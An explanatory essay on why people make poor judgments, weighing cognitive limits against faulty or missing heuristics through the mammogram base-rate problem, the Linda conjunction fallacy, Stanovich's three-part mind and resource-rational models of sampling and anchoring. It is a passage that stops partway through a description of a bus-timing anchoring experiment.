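# Why people decide badly: cognitive limits, faulty heuristics, and what each explanation implies for helping them

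## The question and why the answer matters

Researchers in judgment and decision-making, a field within psychology and economics, study how people estimate chances, weigh options and choose, and how well they do it. Most agree that people sometimes choose worse than they could, but they disagree about why. Some think people run out of memory, attention and time before they can work out the best choice. Others think people rely on poor rules of thumb when they could use better ones.

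The reason people decide badly matters because it seems to suggest how to help them. In *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2024) write that if people use poor heuristics, teaching them better ones should be sufficient. If cognitive limits prevent people from making good decisions, they write, one could argue for handing important decisions partly to computers or policymakers. They state the first conclusion more strongly than the second, and they have a stake in the matter, since they build computer programs that tutor people in planning. Whether these conclusions follow is disputed.

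Teaching here means giving people a better strategy that they can use unaided. It is one form of what psychologists call a boost, an intervention that improves a person's own ability to decide. Outsourcing means letting a computer make all or most of the decision. Nudging means changing how a form or menu presents the options to steer the choice, without banning any option or much changing its cost. The inference covers nudging because, at the word "policymakers", Heindrich and colleagues cite Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who wrote the book *Nudge*.

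### Heuristics, limits and standards

A heuristic is a simple rule for judging or choosing that ignores some of the information or skips some of the calculation. Buying the brand one recognises is an example. The word doesn't imply error, and a good heuristic can save a great deal of trouble. A faulty heuristic is one that does worse than another heuristic the same person could learn and use. That last condition matters a great deal in the dispute, because a person who couldn't learn and use a better rule has a different problem from a person who has merely picked the wrong one.

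A bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of good judgment. The errors tend to go in the same direction, so averaging over many people or attempts does not cancel them out.

A cognitive limit is a lasting bound on memory, attention, computing capacity or time, unlike a momentary lapse. A nurse who misreads a dose because the phone rang will probably read the same chart correctly an hour later, but someone who cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their head will fail again tomorrow. Lapses also push answers up as often as down, and a lapse on one problem doesn't make a lapse on the next more likely. So lapses can't explain an error that most people make in the same direction on problem after problem.

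Whether a choice counts as bad depends on whether it is judged by a normative standard, which describes what an ideal reasoner would do, or a prescriptive one, which describes the best that a person with real limits can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes the statistician Leonard Savage's example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. To satisfy the ideal theory, they would have to compute that digit, even if the computing cost more than the prize. A sensible adviser would tell them to guess. The same entry also gives the example of arithmetic. Peano's axioms define correct arithmetic for children and adults alike, but they don't show how to teach it, and a good curriculum for children differs from one for adults.

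Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, made this gap a subject in its own right. In 1955 he proposed to replace "the global rationality of economic man" with a kind of rational behaviour that fits the information and computing power organisms actually have in their environments. He later called the idea bounded rationality. *The rationality wars* (Gigerenzer, 2024) describes how some theorists took the phrase to mean finding the optimum under constraints, while psychologists of bias took it to mean irrationality. Gerd Gigerenzer acknowledges that he is a party to this dispute. He coined his own term, ecological rationality, because he thought others had taken over Simon's. It refers to the fit between a heuristic and the environment in which someone uses it. Resource rationality, another descendant of Simon's idea, is a standard that weighs the quality of the choices a way of deciding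 leads to against the thinking required.

### One wrong answer, several explanations

Suppose 1% of the women who attend a routine screening have breast cancer. A woman with the disease has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram, and a woman without it has a 9.6% chance. If a woman tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

Picture 1,000 women. Ten have cancer, and the test catches 8 of them. Of the 990 healthy women, about 95 test positive anyway. That makes 103 positive results, of which 8 are real, or about 7.8%. With percentages in place of counts, the calculation is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

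(0.01 × 0.80) ÷ (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.096) ≈ 0.078

The 1% is the base rate, the 80% is the hit rate, and the 9.6% is the false-alarm rate.

In 1982 David Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians given a problem of this kind put the answer between 70% and 80%. A physician who says 75% expects about 77 of those 103 women to have cancer, when only 8 do. *How to Improve the Diagnostic Inferences of Medical Experts* points out that Eddy's study was informal and that he did not say which physicians he had asked. It also describes a 1978 test by Casscells and colleagues in which 27 of 60 staff and students at Harvard Medical School answered 95% to a similar question, and 11 gave the correct answer of 2%. Writing for the Association for Psychological Science, Gigerenzer reports that German doctors most often said 90% to the mammogram question, though their estimates varied a great deal. Eddy's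 sample may therefore partly explain the exact figure of 75%, but it does not explain the overestimate.

Why would an intelligent, trained person say 75%?

The arithmetic may be too hard to do mentally. Someone who starts from the percentages has to multiply twice, add and divide, all with fractions, while remembering the intermediate results. A person who can't keep track of them all may give up and settle near the most prominent number, in which case the 75% answer would result from a cognitive limit. But *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995) describes several shortcuts for such problems. The crudest is to divide the base rate by the false-alarm rate, which here means dividing 1 by 9.6. That single division gives roughly 10%, less than three points from the correct answer of 7.8%. The difficulty of the arithmetic therefore explains why people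 miss 7.8% much better than it explains why they answer 75%.

A defender of the limit account can reply that the strain comes before the calculation, in seeing how the groups fit inside one another: the sick among all women, the positives among the sick, and the positives among the healthy. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, also attribute the error mainly to how people represent the problem and only secondarily to the calculation. But they take that view from earlier theory, and their experiment did not test it.

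Or people may be following a misleading rule. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave 15 problems of this type to 60 University of Salzburg students who did not know Bayes' rule, and asked them to write down their reasoning as they worked. The half who saw the problems with all three percentages, as above, gave 433 answers. In 69, the reasoning was consistent with Bayes' rule. In 67, the student reported the hit rate, and in 32 more the student shifted the hit rate by up to five points, which gives 75% to 85% in the mammogram problem. Another 30 answers came from subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate, which gives about 70%. Eddy's range of 70% to 80% is therefore what one would expect from people using these rules.

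People who report the hit rate confuse the chance of a positive test given cancer with the chance of cancer given a positive test. How much harm this does depends on how common the disease is. Hefter and colleagues cite a calculation by the Robert Koch Institute, Germany's public health agency, for a rapid coronavirus test that catches 80% of infections and wrongly flags 2% of healthy people. When 5 people in 10,000 are infected, a positive result means a 2.0% chance of infection. When 1 in 10 is infected, it means 81.6%. Someone who always answers "80%" is badly wrong in the first case and almost exactly right in the second, so whether the rule is faulty depends on where it is used.

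Another explanation is ignorance. A person who has never learned that the base rate matters may not be committed to a bad rule. They lack the concept that the problem requires, so they use the numbers that seem to be about the patient. The psychologist Keith Stanovich, in Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World*, calls this kind of knowledge mindware and treats its absence as a source of error separate from low intelligence or careless thinking. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency* cites repeated studies in which most physicians did not know how to calculate what a positive test means. *Analysis of Physicians' Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome* suggests that many do not know the rule for multiplying probabilities. But that suggestion is inferred from wrong answers like the ones Eddy collected, so it does little to explain why people give such answers.

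Psychologists usually call this error base-rate neglect, but the name doesn't identify its cause either. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions* (Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues, 2021) offers base-rate neglect as a likely reason why the correct answer looks so surprisingly low. Someone can neglect the base rate because they never learned to use it, because the rule they follow leaves it out, or because they lost track of it halfway through.

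Hefter and colleagues tried to separate firmly held wrong ideas from gaps in knowledge by asking people how sure they were. They gave eight diagnostic problems to 30 physicians and 56 students, scored each answer +1 if right and −1 if wrong, and multiplied the score by a certainty rating from 0 to 4. An error made with full certainty therefore scores −4, and a wild guess scores close to zero. Between 65% and 93% of participants got each problem wrong. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Among the physicians, the 19 specialists and senior doctors did better (−0.15) than the 11 residents (−1.24), but these groups are small, and Hefter and colleagues acknowledge that more analytical doctors may be more likely to reach senior posts.

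Averages this close to zero are consistent with a lot of guessing alongside the confident mistakes, so the study hardly settles which is more common. The distinction still matters in practice, because educational researchers generally consider misconceptions harder to correct by teaching than missing knowledge. Two doctors who both say 75% might need different lessons, one to learn a missing concept and the other to correct a false belief.

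Finally, people may answer badly because of the way a question is worded. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage stated the same facts as counts of people instead of probabilities, the share of answers that followed Bayes' rule rose from 16% to 46%.

Of the possible explanations, the evidence makes only lapses unlikely as a general account. Random slips would not lead 95 out of 100 physicians to overshoot. In the study by Hefter and colleagues, scores on the eight problems also had high internal consistency (0.82, where 1 is perfect), as they would if each person brought a stable way of thinking to all of them. Some of that consistency may come from the certainty ratings, since a confident person tends to be confident throughout.

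Lasting limits and faulty rules are harder to tell apart, because both produce the same mistake again on a second attempt. The test is whether the mistake can be corrected without changing the person's capacity. In *Repeated exposure rivals lightweight training in Bayesian inference*, Pighin, Ghin and Tentori (2026) gave 256 people in the United Kingdom problems about a fictitious disease, stated as counts. One group only worked through more problems of the same kind, without instruction or feedback. Among those in this group who had to say what a positive result meant, accuracy rose from 35% to 60% within a day or so, and it was still 59% more than a week later. Nobody's memory or attention grew in that time, so people must have been able to avoid many of these errors from the start. Even so, about four in ten answers were still wrong. Pighin and colleagues also found that the wrong answers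 varied so much that the standard list of faulty rules captured them only weakly, which is a reason not to attribute them all to one misleading shortcut.

Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the mental load is too great, the obvious remedy is to give the doctor a calculator or have software report the 7.8% directly. If the doctor uses a faulty rule or lacks a concept, teaching would help. If the format is confusing, the test report can be written more clearly, and the doctor doesn't have to change.

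### The camps and what they risk

Stanovich sorted the sides in this debate into three camps, and his labels are still used. Meliorists think that human reasoning is not as good as it could be, and that people can learn to do better. Panglossians, named after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*, assume that people reason as well as anyone could ask, and suspect that experiments suggesting otherwise do not reflect real decisions. Apologists, who stand in between, grant that people often fall short of the ideal, but do not call this irrational when limits of memory, perception or knowledge prevented anything better. Stanovich gives Simon's bounded rationality as the model case. A Meliorist would say that the physician who says 75% needs a course in probability. A Panglossian would ask whether the physician understood the question as the experimenter meant it, and an Apologist would ask whether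 anyone could be expected to do that calculation unaided.

Stanovich also argues in his Quillette essay that if the Panglossians are wrong, people are left with errors that teaching could have corrected, and if the Meliorists are wrong, effort is wasted on training that no one needed. Apologists see little hope of changing the mind itself and prefer to present information in a form that suits it. He complains that they sometimes overlook how disabling an old mental habit can become when people in a technological society face a problem the habit did not evolve to handle. He says he was once a strong Meliorist and has since moved some way toward the other two camps.

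Governments have already acted on one of the answers. Gigerenzer argues that the case for nudging depends on the claim that biases are stubborn. If people cannot shed their errors, the argument goes, officials may arrange choices to protect them from themselves. Britain set up a Behavioural Insights Team, nicknamed the "Nudge Squad", and President Obama put Sunstein in charge of the White House office that reviews federal regulation. Gigerenzer regards much of this as a mistake, because he thinks many of the supposed biases are sensible responses to an uncertain world. But a bias can be stubborn even when the person is capable of doing better. Someone might have all the memory and time that a better rule requires and still go back to the old one, and neither half of the inference that Heindrich and colleagues describe quite covers that case.

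## The view that people use faulty rules or lack good ones

Meliorists think that many bad decisions come from people who could follow a better rule and don't, or who never learned one. Much of their evidence comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, whose first joint article, in 1971, was about researchers with good training in statistics. In his Nobel lecture, *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, Kahneman (2002) recalls that these experts knew the relevant principles well but paid too little attention to sample size when they judged by intuition. For example, a scientist might run an experiment on too few people because the number feels about right. Kahneman and Tversky noticed the same mistake in themselves. They went on to look for other systematic errors and infer the rule of thumb behind each one, an approach that psychologists call the heuristics-and-biases programme.

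### Answering an easier question

Kahneman and Shane Frederick later explained many of these rules of thumb as attribute substitution, in which someone who faces a hard question answers a related, easier one, usually without noticing. For example, someone asked what share of long-distance relationships end within a year may answer according to how easily they can think of couples who split up.

The best-known case is representativeness, in which people judge how probable something is by how well it matches a stereotype or mental model. This often works, because common things tend to be typical. But the more representative of two things can be the less common one, and people recognize this when asked directly. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report that 65% of one group thought it more representative of a Hollywood actress to have divorced more than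 four times than to vote Democratic, while 83% of another group said that more actresses vote Democratic.

To test for substitution, Kahneman and Tversky invented a graduate student called Tom W., who was tidy-minded, a dull writer, fond of corny puns and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another estimated how many students each field had. The fields Tom resembled most tended to be those estimated to be smaller (a correlation of −0.65). A third group, all graduate students in psychology, learned that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, based on dubious personality tests. They then ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them.

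Anyone who took that warning seriously would have relied on the size of the fields. But the ranking by probability matched the ranking by resemblance almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97). This correlation is between group averages, which can hide disagreement among individuals. But Kahneman points out that the averages were spread widely, which would not happen unless most people ranked the fields in much the same order.

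### The Linda problem

Tversky and Kahneman then looked for a case in which resemblance would lead people to break an obvious rule. They described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

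That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose 1,000 women fit the description and 20 of them work as bank tellers. However many of those 20 are feminists, there can't be more than 20. The general principle is the conjunction rule:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

The probability of both A and B can't exceed the probability of A, whatever the numbers are and whether or not A and B are related. Tversky and Kahneman use the term "conjunction fallacy" for violations of this rule that people make when they compare the two possibilities directly.

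Substituting resemblance for probability produces the error because adding a detail can make a description fit Linda better but can never make it more probable. When 88 other students ranked statements about Linda by how well she resembled a typical member of each group, 85% put the feminist bank teller above the plain bank teller, which is sensible as a judgment of resemblance.

Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the problem once they saw both statements together, especially if they had studied statistics. But when people ranked eight statements by probability, 89% of students with no background in statistics made the error, as did 85% of doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. Physicians did no better on similar problems about patients. One problem asked whether a woman with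 a blood clot in the lung was more likely to have partial paralysis, a very unusual symptom, or partial paralysis together with shortness of breath, a typical one. On average across the problems, 91% of the 103 practising physicians ranked the combination higher.

The physicians and doctoral students were surely able to understand that a part cannot be larger than the whole. Kahneman thinks they failed to use what they knew because people don't notice when they substitute an easier question for the one they were asked. The answer to the easier question comes quickly and feels right, so they have little reason to check it. To study what brings statistical rules to mind, the psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues gave people problems with the same structure but different subject matter. People were most likely to reason statistically about games of chance, sometimes did so about sports,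 and rarely did so about an individual's psychology. They plainly had some statistical rules, which Nisbett called statistical heuristics, but often didn't apply them.

### Stanovich's three-part mind

Stanovich has tried to sort such errors by what goes wrong in the person's thinking. He starts from the distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, which Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace to theories of the 1970s and 1980s. He then divides deliberate thinking in two, which gives three parts.

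The autonomous mind is his name for everything quick and automatic, such as recognising a face or flinching at a loud noise. The algorithmic mind carries out deliberate thought, and IQ tests measure how well it works. One of its main functions is to keep imagined situations separate from the real one, so that someone wondering whether a sofa will fit up the stairs can picture turning it without coming to believe that the real sofa has moved. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals and habits of thought, including whether they gather evidence before making up their mind and whether they weigh the pros and cons before they act. A person can therefore be very good at deliberate thought but seldom engage in it.

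Stanovich thinks this is common. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he calls people cognitive misers, meaning that they tend to use whichever way of thinking takes the least effort, even if it is less accurate. The resulting errors take several forms, depending on how far the person's thinking gets.

Sometimes people hardly reason before they answer. In one problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Almost everyone first thinks the ball costs 10 cents, and 47 of 93 Princeton students gave that answer. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. One addition would have exposed the mistake, so it is hard to blame a lack of cognitive capacity.

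At other times people think, but stop too soon. In one puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? More than 80% of people say this cannot be determined, because they don't know whether Anne is married. The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is a married person looking at George, and if she isn't, Jack is a married person looking at her. Stanovich says that most people can work through both possibilities when they know they have to, as when "cannot be determined" is not offered as an answer.

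People may also see that their first answer is wrong and give in to it anyway. Stanovich discusses an experiment in which people could win a dollar by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two cans. One can held 1 red bean out of 10, and the other held 8 out of 100. Between 30% and 40% of people drew from the larger can, although it gave them an 8% chance instead of 10%. Many knew the odds were worse, and one explained that there seemed to be more ways to win.

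Cognitive limits are most likely to matter in this last kind of error, which Stanovich calls override failure. In his account, the algorithmic mind has to suppress the automatic response and replace it with a better one, and someone with little attention to spare may not manage it. Limited attention can hardly be the whole explanation for the jelly bean error, though, since comparing 8% with 10% takes almost no effort.

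The other errors in Stanovich's scheme are problems of knowledge, or "mindware", a word he takes from the psychologist David Perkins. Suppose 200 patients improve after a new treatment and 75 do not, while among patients who go without it 50 improve and 15 do not. Most people say the treatment works, but 73% of the treated patients improved, compared with 77% of the untreated. Each figure takes only a simple division, but someone who has never learned to ask about a comparison group lacks the knowledge that would prompt them to work out the second one.

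Sometimes people decide badly because they have acquired knowledge they would be better off without, which Stanovich calls contaminated mindware. It leads to harmful actions and resists criticism. *A Taxonomy of Bias*, an online summary of his book on the subject, gives the example of psychotherapists in the 1980s who thought they could recover buried memories of childhood abuse. They treated a patient's belief that the abuse had happened as proof that it had, and didn't look for independent evidence. Courts convicted several people as a result. Missing and contaminated knowledge are both different from a shortage of memory or attention, though people with more memory and attention may learn more at school.

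The categories overlap. In his Scientific American article, Stanovich lists the conjunction error among the habits of the cognitive miser, while the summary of his book puts it under missing knowledge of probability. The difference matters in practice because someone who lacks the rule needs to be taught it, while someone who forgets to use it may only need a reminder. In a later chapter, *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich says that rational thinking depends on detecting that a first answer may be wrong, overriding it, and having the mindware to replace it. Problems differ in how much they require of each ability, so a person's errors can give some idea of where their thinking failed.

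The Linda results suggest that both explanations are right, for different people. When students without statistics rated how probable the two statements were on a nine-point scale, 82% rated "feminist bank teller" higher than "bank teller". Among social science graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% did. When the same two statements appeared in a list of eight, training made no difference. The trained students knew the rule but needed a reminder of it in the question. In interviews, most untrained students noticed that one group contained the other, but did not see that the feminist bank teller therefore could not be more probable.

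### Why the errors look correctable

Teaching people the rule would have little point if they made these mistakes because the right answer took too much working out, but the Linda problem takes no arithmetic. Some other biases also appear without any arithmetic. In 1988 Jonathan Baron and John Hershey found that people rated a decision as better when it happened to turn out well, even though the decision-maker had the same information in both cases. The conjunction error counts as a mistake even by a prescriptive standard, an idea Baron has done much to develop, because the correct answer is no harder to reach than the wrong one.

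People also follow the rule when nothing distracts them from it. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and called Linda only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the feminist bank teller below the bank teller. Small changes to a question can also help, without improving people's memory or teaching them statistics. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. 65% of the students gave the second group the larger percentage, which is impossible. The error rate fell to 31% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55, to 25% when they instead estimated counts out of 100 men, and to 11% with both changes.

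Meliorists also point out that people often accept the correct rule once someone shows it to them. Tversky and Kahneman call a judgment a fallacy only if most people who make it would agree, after a suitable explanation, that they had made a real mistake of reasoning and not just of wording, that they would probably have repeated it, and that they should have known better. When Tversky and Kahneman showed 24 physicians their own conjunction errors, the physicians did not defend their answers, and most seemed surprised and dismayed.

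The evidence that people accept correction is weaker than these physicians' responses suggest. People may go along with an expert who has just pointed out their mistake. One student, after conceding the point, said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion." When Tversky and Kahneman gave 58 students two arguments about Linda without saying which was right, 65% preferred the argument that she resembles a feminist more than she resembles a bank teller. A minority chose the correct argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

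Explanation also does not always persuade people to accept the textbook answer. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Tversky gave people the arguments for and against the principle that someone making a choice should ignore any outcome that will be the same whichever option they pick. People found the arguments against it at least as convincing, and did not tend to change their choices to fit it. Stanovich and Richard West later explained the standard answer to two problems much like the mammogram one, and few people moved towards it. If people's acceptance of a standard shows that their error is real and correctable, their refusal to accept it should count as evidence against this. The conjunction rule does fairly well on this test, but some other standards do not.

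A person can also accept a rule and still not use it next time. Kahneman thinks statistical training doesn't remove intuitions such as representativeness, and only lets people avoid some of the errors when conditions are favourable. Everyday life seldom sets the two statements side by side, as an experiment can. A doctor considering one diagnosis usually has no broader alternative in view to compare it with. So there is strong evidence that people can do better, but weaker evidence that they will do so without a reminder.

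### Objections

In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics* (1996), Gigerenzer argues that the problems mislead people. In ordinary English "probable" can mean plausible, and "and" does not always mean what it does in logic. He cites studies in which some 20% to 50% of participants seemed to take "Linda is a bank teller" to mean that she is not a feminist, and another 10% to 20% seemed to hear "and" as "if". People who read the problem in these ways can choose the feminist bank teller without breaking any rule. He regards such inferences as signs of intelligence, because listeners have to work out what a speaker means.

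Tversky and Kahneman had anticipated part of this objection. When they reworded the statement that Linda is a bank teller to make clear that she might or might not be a feminist, 57% of students still rated the feminist bank teller as more probable, down from 85%. The drop suggests that misreading explains some of the original result, but not most of it. They had also asked 62 of the physicians whether they took the rare symptom to be the patient's only one, and 60 said no.

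They then tried a version that did not use the word "probable". Students chose a sequence of colours to bet on, and would win $25 if it turned up somewhere in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The shorter sequence must appear whenever the longer one does, so it is the better bet. But the longer one contains more green, the die's more common colour, and 65% of the 125 students who played for real money chose it. When other students read an argument for each sequence, 76% picked the correct argument, far more than in the Linda problem.

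Gigerenzer replies that errors on both the Linda and the dice problems mostly disappear when people estimate counts. With Linda, the error rate falls from about 85% to 20% or less. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because counts make it easier to see that one group is part of the other, while Gigerenzer and his colleagues think counts remove the ambiguity of words like "probable". The heart attack survey supports Tversky and Kahneman's explanation, because its questions asked for percentages and didn't use the word "probable", yet counts still cut the errors sharply.

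Another objection is to using probability theory as the standard. Some statisticians hold that it applies only to events that can happen repeatedly, and so not to one woman's job. Gigerenzer (1991) concluded that most of the supposed errors do not violate probability theory. But when Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on to win $10, 56% chose the feminist bank teller, although a bet on the bank teller would win in every case where theirs did and in some others. That is a poor choice whatever probability means, so the bets are a good answer to the objection in Linda's case. The objection is stronger for the mammogram problem, where a doctor has to decide which group of women the patient belongs to before any base rate applies.

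In 1993, Richard Larrick and colleagues suggested another way to settle which standard is right. They argued that if intelligence helps people reach their goals, more intelligent people should be more likely to use the better rules, so their choices give a clue to which rules those are. The drawback for a Meliorist is that more intelligent people may use a rule more often because it is good or because it takes ability to use.

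Gigerenzer's last complaint is that the heuristics are too vague to explain anything. Psychologists say that people who neglect base rates are relying on representativeness, but if people give base rates too much weight, psychologists can say they are anchoring, or sticking too close to a number they started with. With these two labels, they can explain almost any result after the fact. The Tom W. and Linda studies partly answer this, because one group's ratings of resemblance predicted another group's judgments of probability. Someone who knows that people are relying on resemblance can therefore predict which mistakes they will make.

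It is much harder to predict when people will rely on resemblance and when they will think of the statistical rule. That depends on what comes to mind, and Kahneman admits there is no general theory of this and no prospect of one soon. He thinks experiments have shown enough to make up for it, and Nisbett did find that people are more likely to overlook the statistics when they judge a person than when they judge a game of dice. But a teacher who wants to warn students about representativeness can give them only a few such rough hints about when to be on their guard.

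## The view that people make good use of limited minds

If thinking takes time and effort, people should think hard when it is worth the trouble and take a shortcut when it isn't. This idea could help predict when people will settle for a quick answer, which Kahneman admits his own account cannot do. Its supporters include Thomas Griffiths, Samuel Gershman and Falk Lieder, who also helped build the planning tutor that Heindrich and colleagues describe. They argue that many biases are a side effect of saving effort sensibly. Their view combines two claims that need separate evidence.

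### Two claims about limits

People fairly clearly can't work out the ideal answer to most real problems. Simon's example was chess, where a player looking for the best move would have to consider about 10¹²⁰ possible continuations. The number of possibilities can also grow very quickly in everyday problems. Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) point out in *One and Done* that six variables can be causally related in more than 3 million ways. But this leaves open how well people choose, because even someone who picked chess moves at random would have the same limit.

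The stronger claim is that the heuristics people use are close to the best their limits allow. Lieder (2020) says that two well-known biases, anchoring and availability, reflect the rational use of finite time and limited cognitive resources. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes computational rationality, a field whose researchers see human irrationality as the result of rational techniques carried out with limited resources. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) keeps the two claims separate, dealing with what a procedure can compute but not with which departure from the ideal is best.

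The stronger claim would leave teachers little to do, since people who already use the best rule their minds allow can't be taught a better one.

### Scoring a strategy

Resource-rational theorists score a strategy by what it earns minus what it costs to carry out:

RR(h, e) = E[reward] − λE[N]

Here h is the heuristic, e is the environment in which someone uses it, N is the number of mental operations the heuristic takes, and λ is how much each operation counts against it. E is the average over the situations in that environment.

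Suppose a shopper who reads ten phone contracts can expect to save £60, and one who reads only three can expect to save £45. If reading a contract takes £5 worth of the shopper's time, reading ten gives a net gain of £60 − £50 = £10, and reading three gives £45 − £15 = £30. The shopper should read three and accept a smaller expected saving. If reading a contract took only £1 worth of time, the net gains would be £50 and £42, and the shopper should read all ten.

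Lieder and Griffiths (2020) give a more general version in *Resource-rational analysis*. They score a heuristic by how good the resulting decisions are, minus the value of whatever else the person could have done with the same time and attention. The resource-rational heuristic is the one with the highest score among those the person's brain can carry out.

Much depends on which heuristics belong on that list. Lieder and Griffiths say the mind can count and recall memories, for example, but can't apply Bayes' theorem. Yet some of the students in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study reasoned in line with Bayes' rule without any instruction. If the list includes only what a person can do today, then someone who has never heard of base rates is doing their best when they ignore them, and missing knowledge counts as a cognitive limit. If the list includes everything the person could learn to do, ignoring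 base rates is a mistake that teaching could correct. So part of the disagreement with the Meliorists is about where to draw the line between what people can't do and what they haven't learned.

Lieder and Griffiths relax the standard further. Since nobody knows the environment perfectly, they suggest judging a heuristic by how well it can be expected to work given what the person has learned or inherited. This is fairer to people, but it makes the standard easier to meet.

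### When one guess is enough

Vul and colleagues describe a driver choosing between a bridge and a tunnel on the way to the airport. Suppose that, given everything the driver knows, the bridge has a 70% chance of being faster. A driver who reasoned exactly would always take the bridge and would be right 70% of the time.

Another driver might simply imagine how the traffic could turn out and take whichever route is faster in that imagined case. Vul and colleagues call each imagined case a sample, and assume that people imagine each possibility as often as its probability warrants. If p is the chance that the likelier option is right, and q is the chance that most of a person's samples favour it, then

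accuracy = qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

With one sample, q equals p, so accuracy is 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With three samples, the majority favours the bridge about 78% of the time, and accuracy rises to about 61%. Five samples give about 63%. The first sample adds eight percentage points to the 50% expected from a coin toss, and the next two together add about three.

Suppose a right choice scores 1, a wrong choice scores 0, and each sample subtracts 0.02. On average, one sample then scores 0.56, three score about 0.55, five score about 0.53, and a coin toss scores 0.50. Exact reasoning scores 0.70 before any deduction, so if each of its operations also subtracts 0.02, it does worse than a single sample once it takes more than seven.

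Vul and colleagues take into account the time each choice takes. Suppose someone has five minutes to make as many such choices as possible, winning $1 for each right answer and losing $1 for each wrong one. Acting on a choice takes three seconds and imagining a sample takes one. With one sample per choice, they can make 75 choices and expect to win $12.00. With three samples they choose better, but they can make only 50 choices and expect to win $11.36. Averaging over all possible odds, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than ten times as long as sampling. If wrong answers lose no money and acting is quick enough, guessing without any samples can be best.

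There is some evidence that people answer in this way. In one study, people guessed the total baking time of a cake that had been in the oven for 45 minutes. The median answer was close to the ideal prediction, but individual answers were spread out much as real baking times are, as if each person had thought of only a cake or two. In another study, people learned to sort objects into two categories. Their average answers fitted those of an ideal reasoner who weighed every possible rule, but each person seemed to use only one or a few rules.

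These results suggest that people sample, but not that they do it because it is worthwhile. The argument for stopping early depends on an assumption about how long a sample takes, and it suits small decisions that come one after another. Someone deciding whether to have an operation doesn't need to save time for more decisions of the same kind. Lieder and Griffiths accept that the best number of samples rises with the stakes, so by their own standard a single sample would be a bad choice for that decision.

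### Anchoring as sensible stopping

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it stopped on. They then asked people to estimate the percentage. Those who had seen a high number gave higher estimates, although the number was plainly random. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a first number, the anchor, and adjust it, but not far enough.

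Lieder (2017), in *The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources*, asks whether it is a mistake to stop short. In his model, a person starts at the anchor and considers a small random change. They adopt the change if it makes the estimate more plausible, and sometimes even if it doesn't. Each step costs time. On average, each step removes about the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the early steps help a lot and the later ones very little. The person should take the number of steps t that minimises

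E[cost of the error after t steps] + γt

where γ is the cost of a step. This is the same trade-off as before, with γ in the place of λ.

Many people estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest by starting from 100°C and adjusting down. Suppose someone would settle on 70°C if they thought for long enough. Each step of adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap, and the person loses one point for each degree of error and two points for each step. The first step lowers the estimate by 6 degrees and the fifth by about 2.5. A sixth would lower it by slightly less than 2, and so save fewer than the two points lost by taking it. The person should therefore stop after five steps, at about 80°C. If they lost four points for each step, they should stop after two, at about 89°C. An observer who didn't know about the points lost for each step would think the person hadn't adjusted far enough.

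Lieder fitted the model to earlier experiments and reproduced ten findings about anchoring. One that had puzzled psychologists was that paying people to be accurate weakened the pull of anchors they came up with themselves, but usually not of anchors the experimenter supplied. Some researchers had concluded that two different processes were at work. Lieder found that people knew much less about the quantities in the questions with supplied anchors. When nearby values all seem about equally plausible, extra steps mostly wander back and forth. From the questions where people came up with their own anchors, he estimated that they took five steps without a reward and nine with one, and he used these numbers to predict answers to the questions with supplied anchors. The model's estimates moved about 44% of the way from the anchor to the right answer with or without the reward, which matched the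 original experiment's finding that the reward made no difference.

### Charging people for time and error

In these older experiments nobody knew how much participants valued their time. In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018) set the penalties for time and error. People learned a bus's departure pattern from ten past departures and then predicted when a passenger would get on, given when the passenger had reached the stop. In some rounds they lost 30 points for every second they took, in others 10 points for each unit of error, and in the rest they lost points for both or for neither. The first experiment, with 24 people in the analysis, supplied no anchor. In the second, with 43 people, each prediction followed a question about whether the passenger would leave before or after a particular time.

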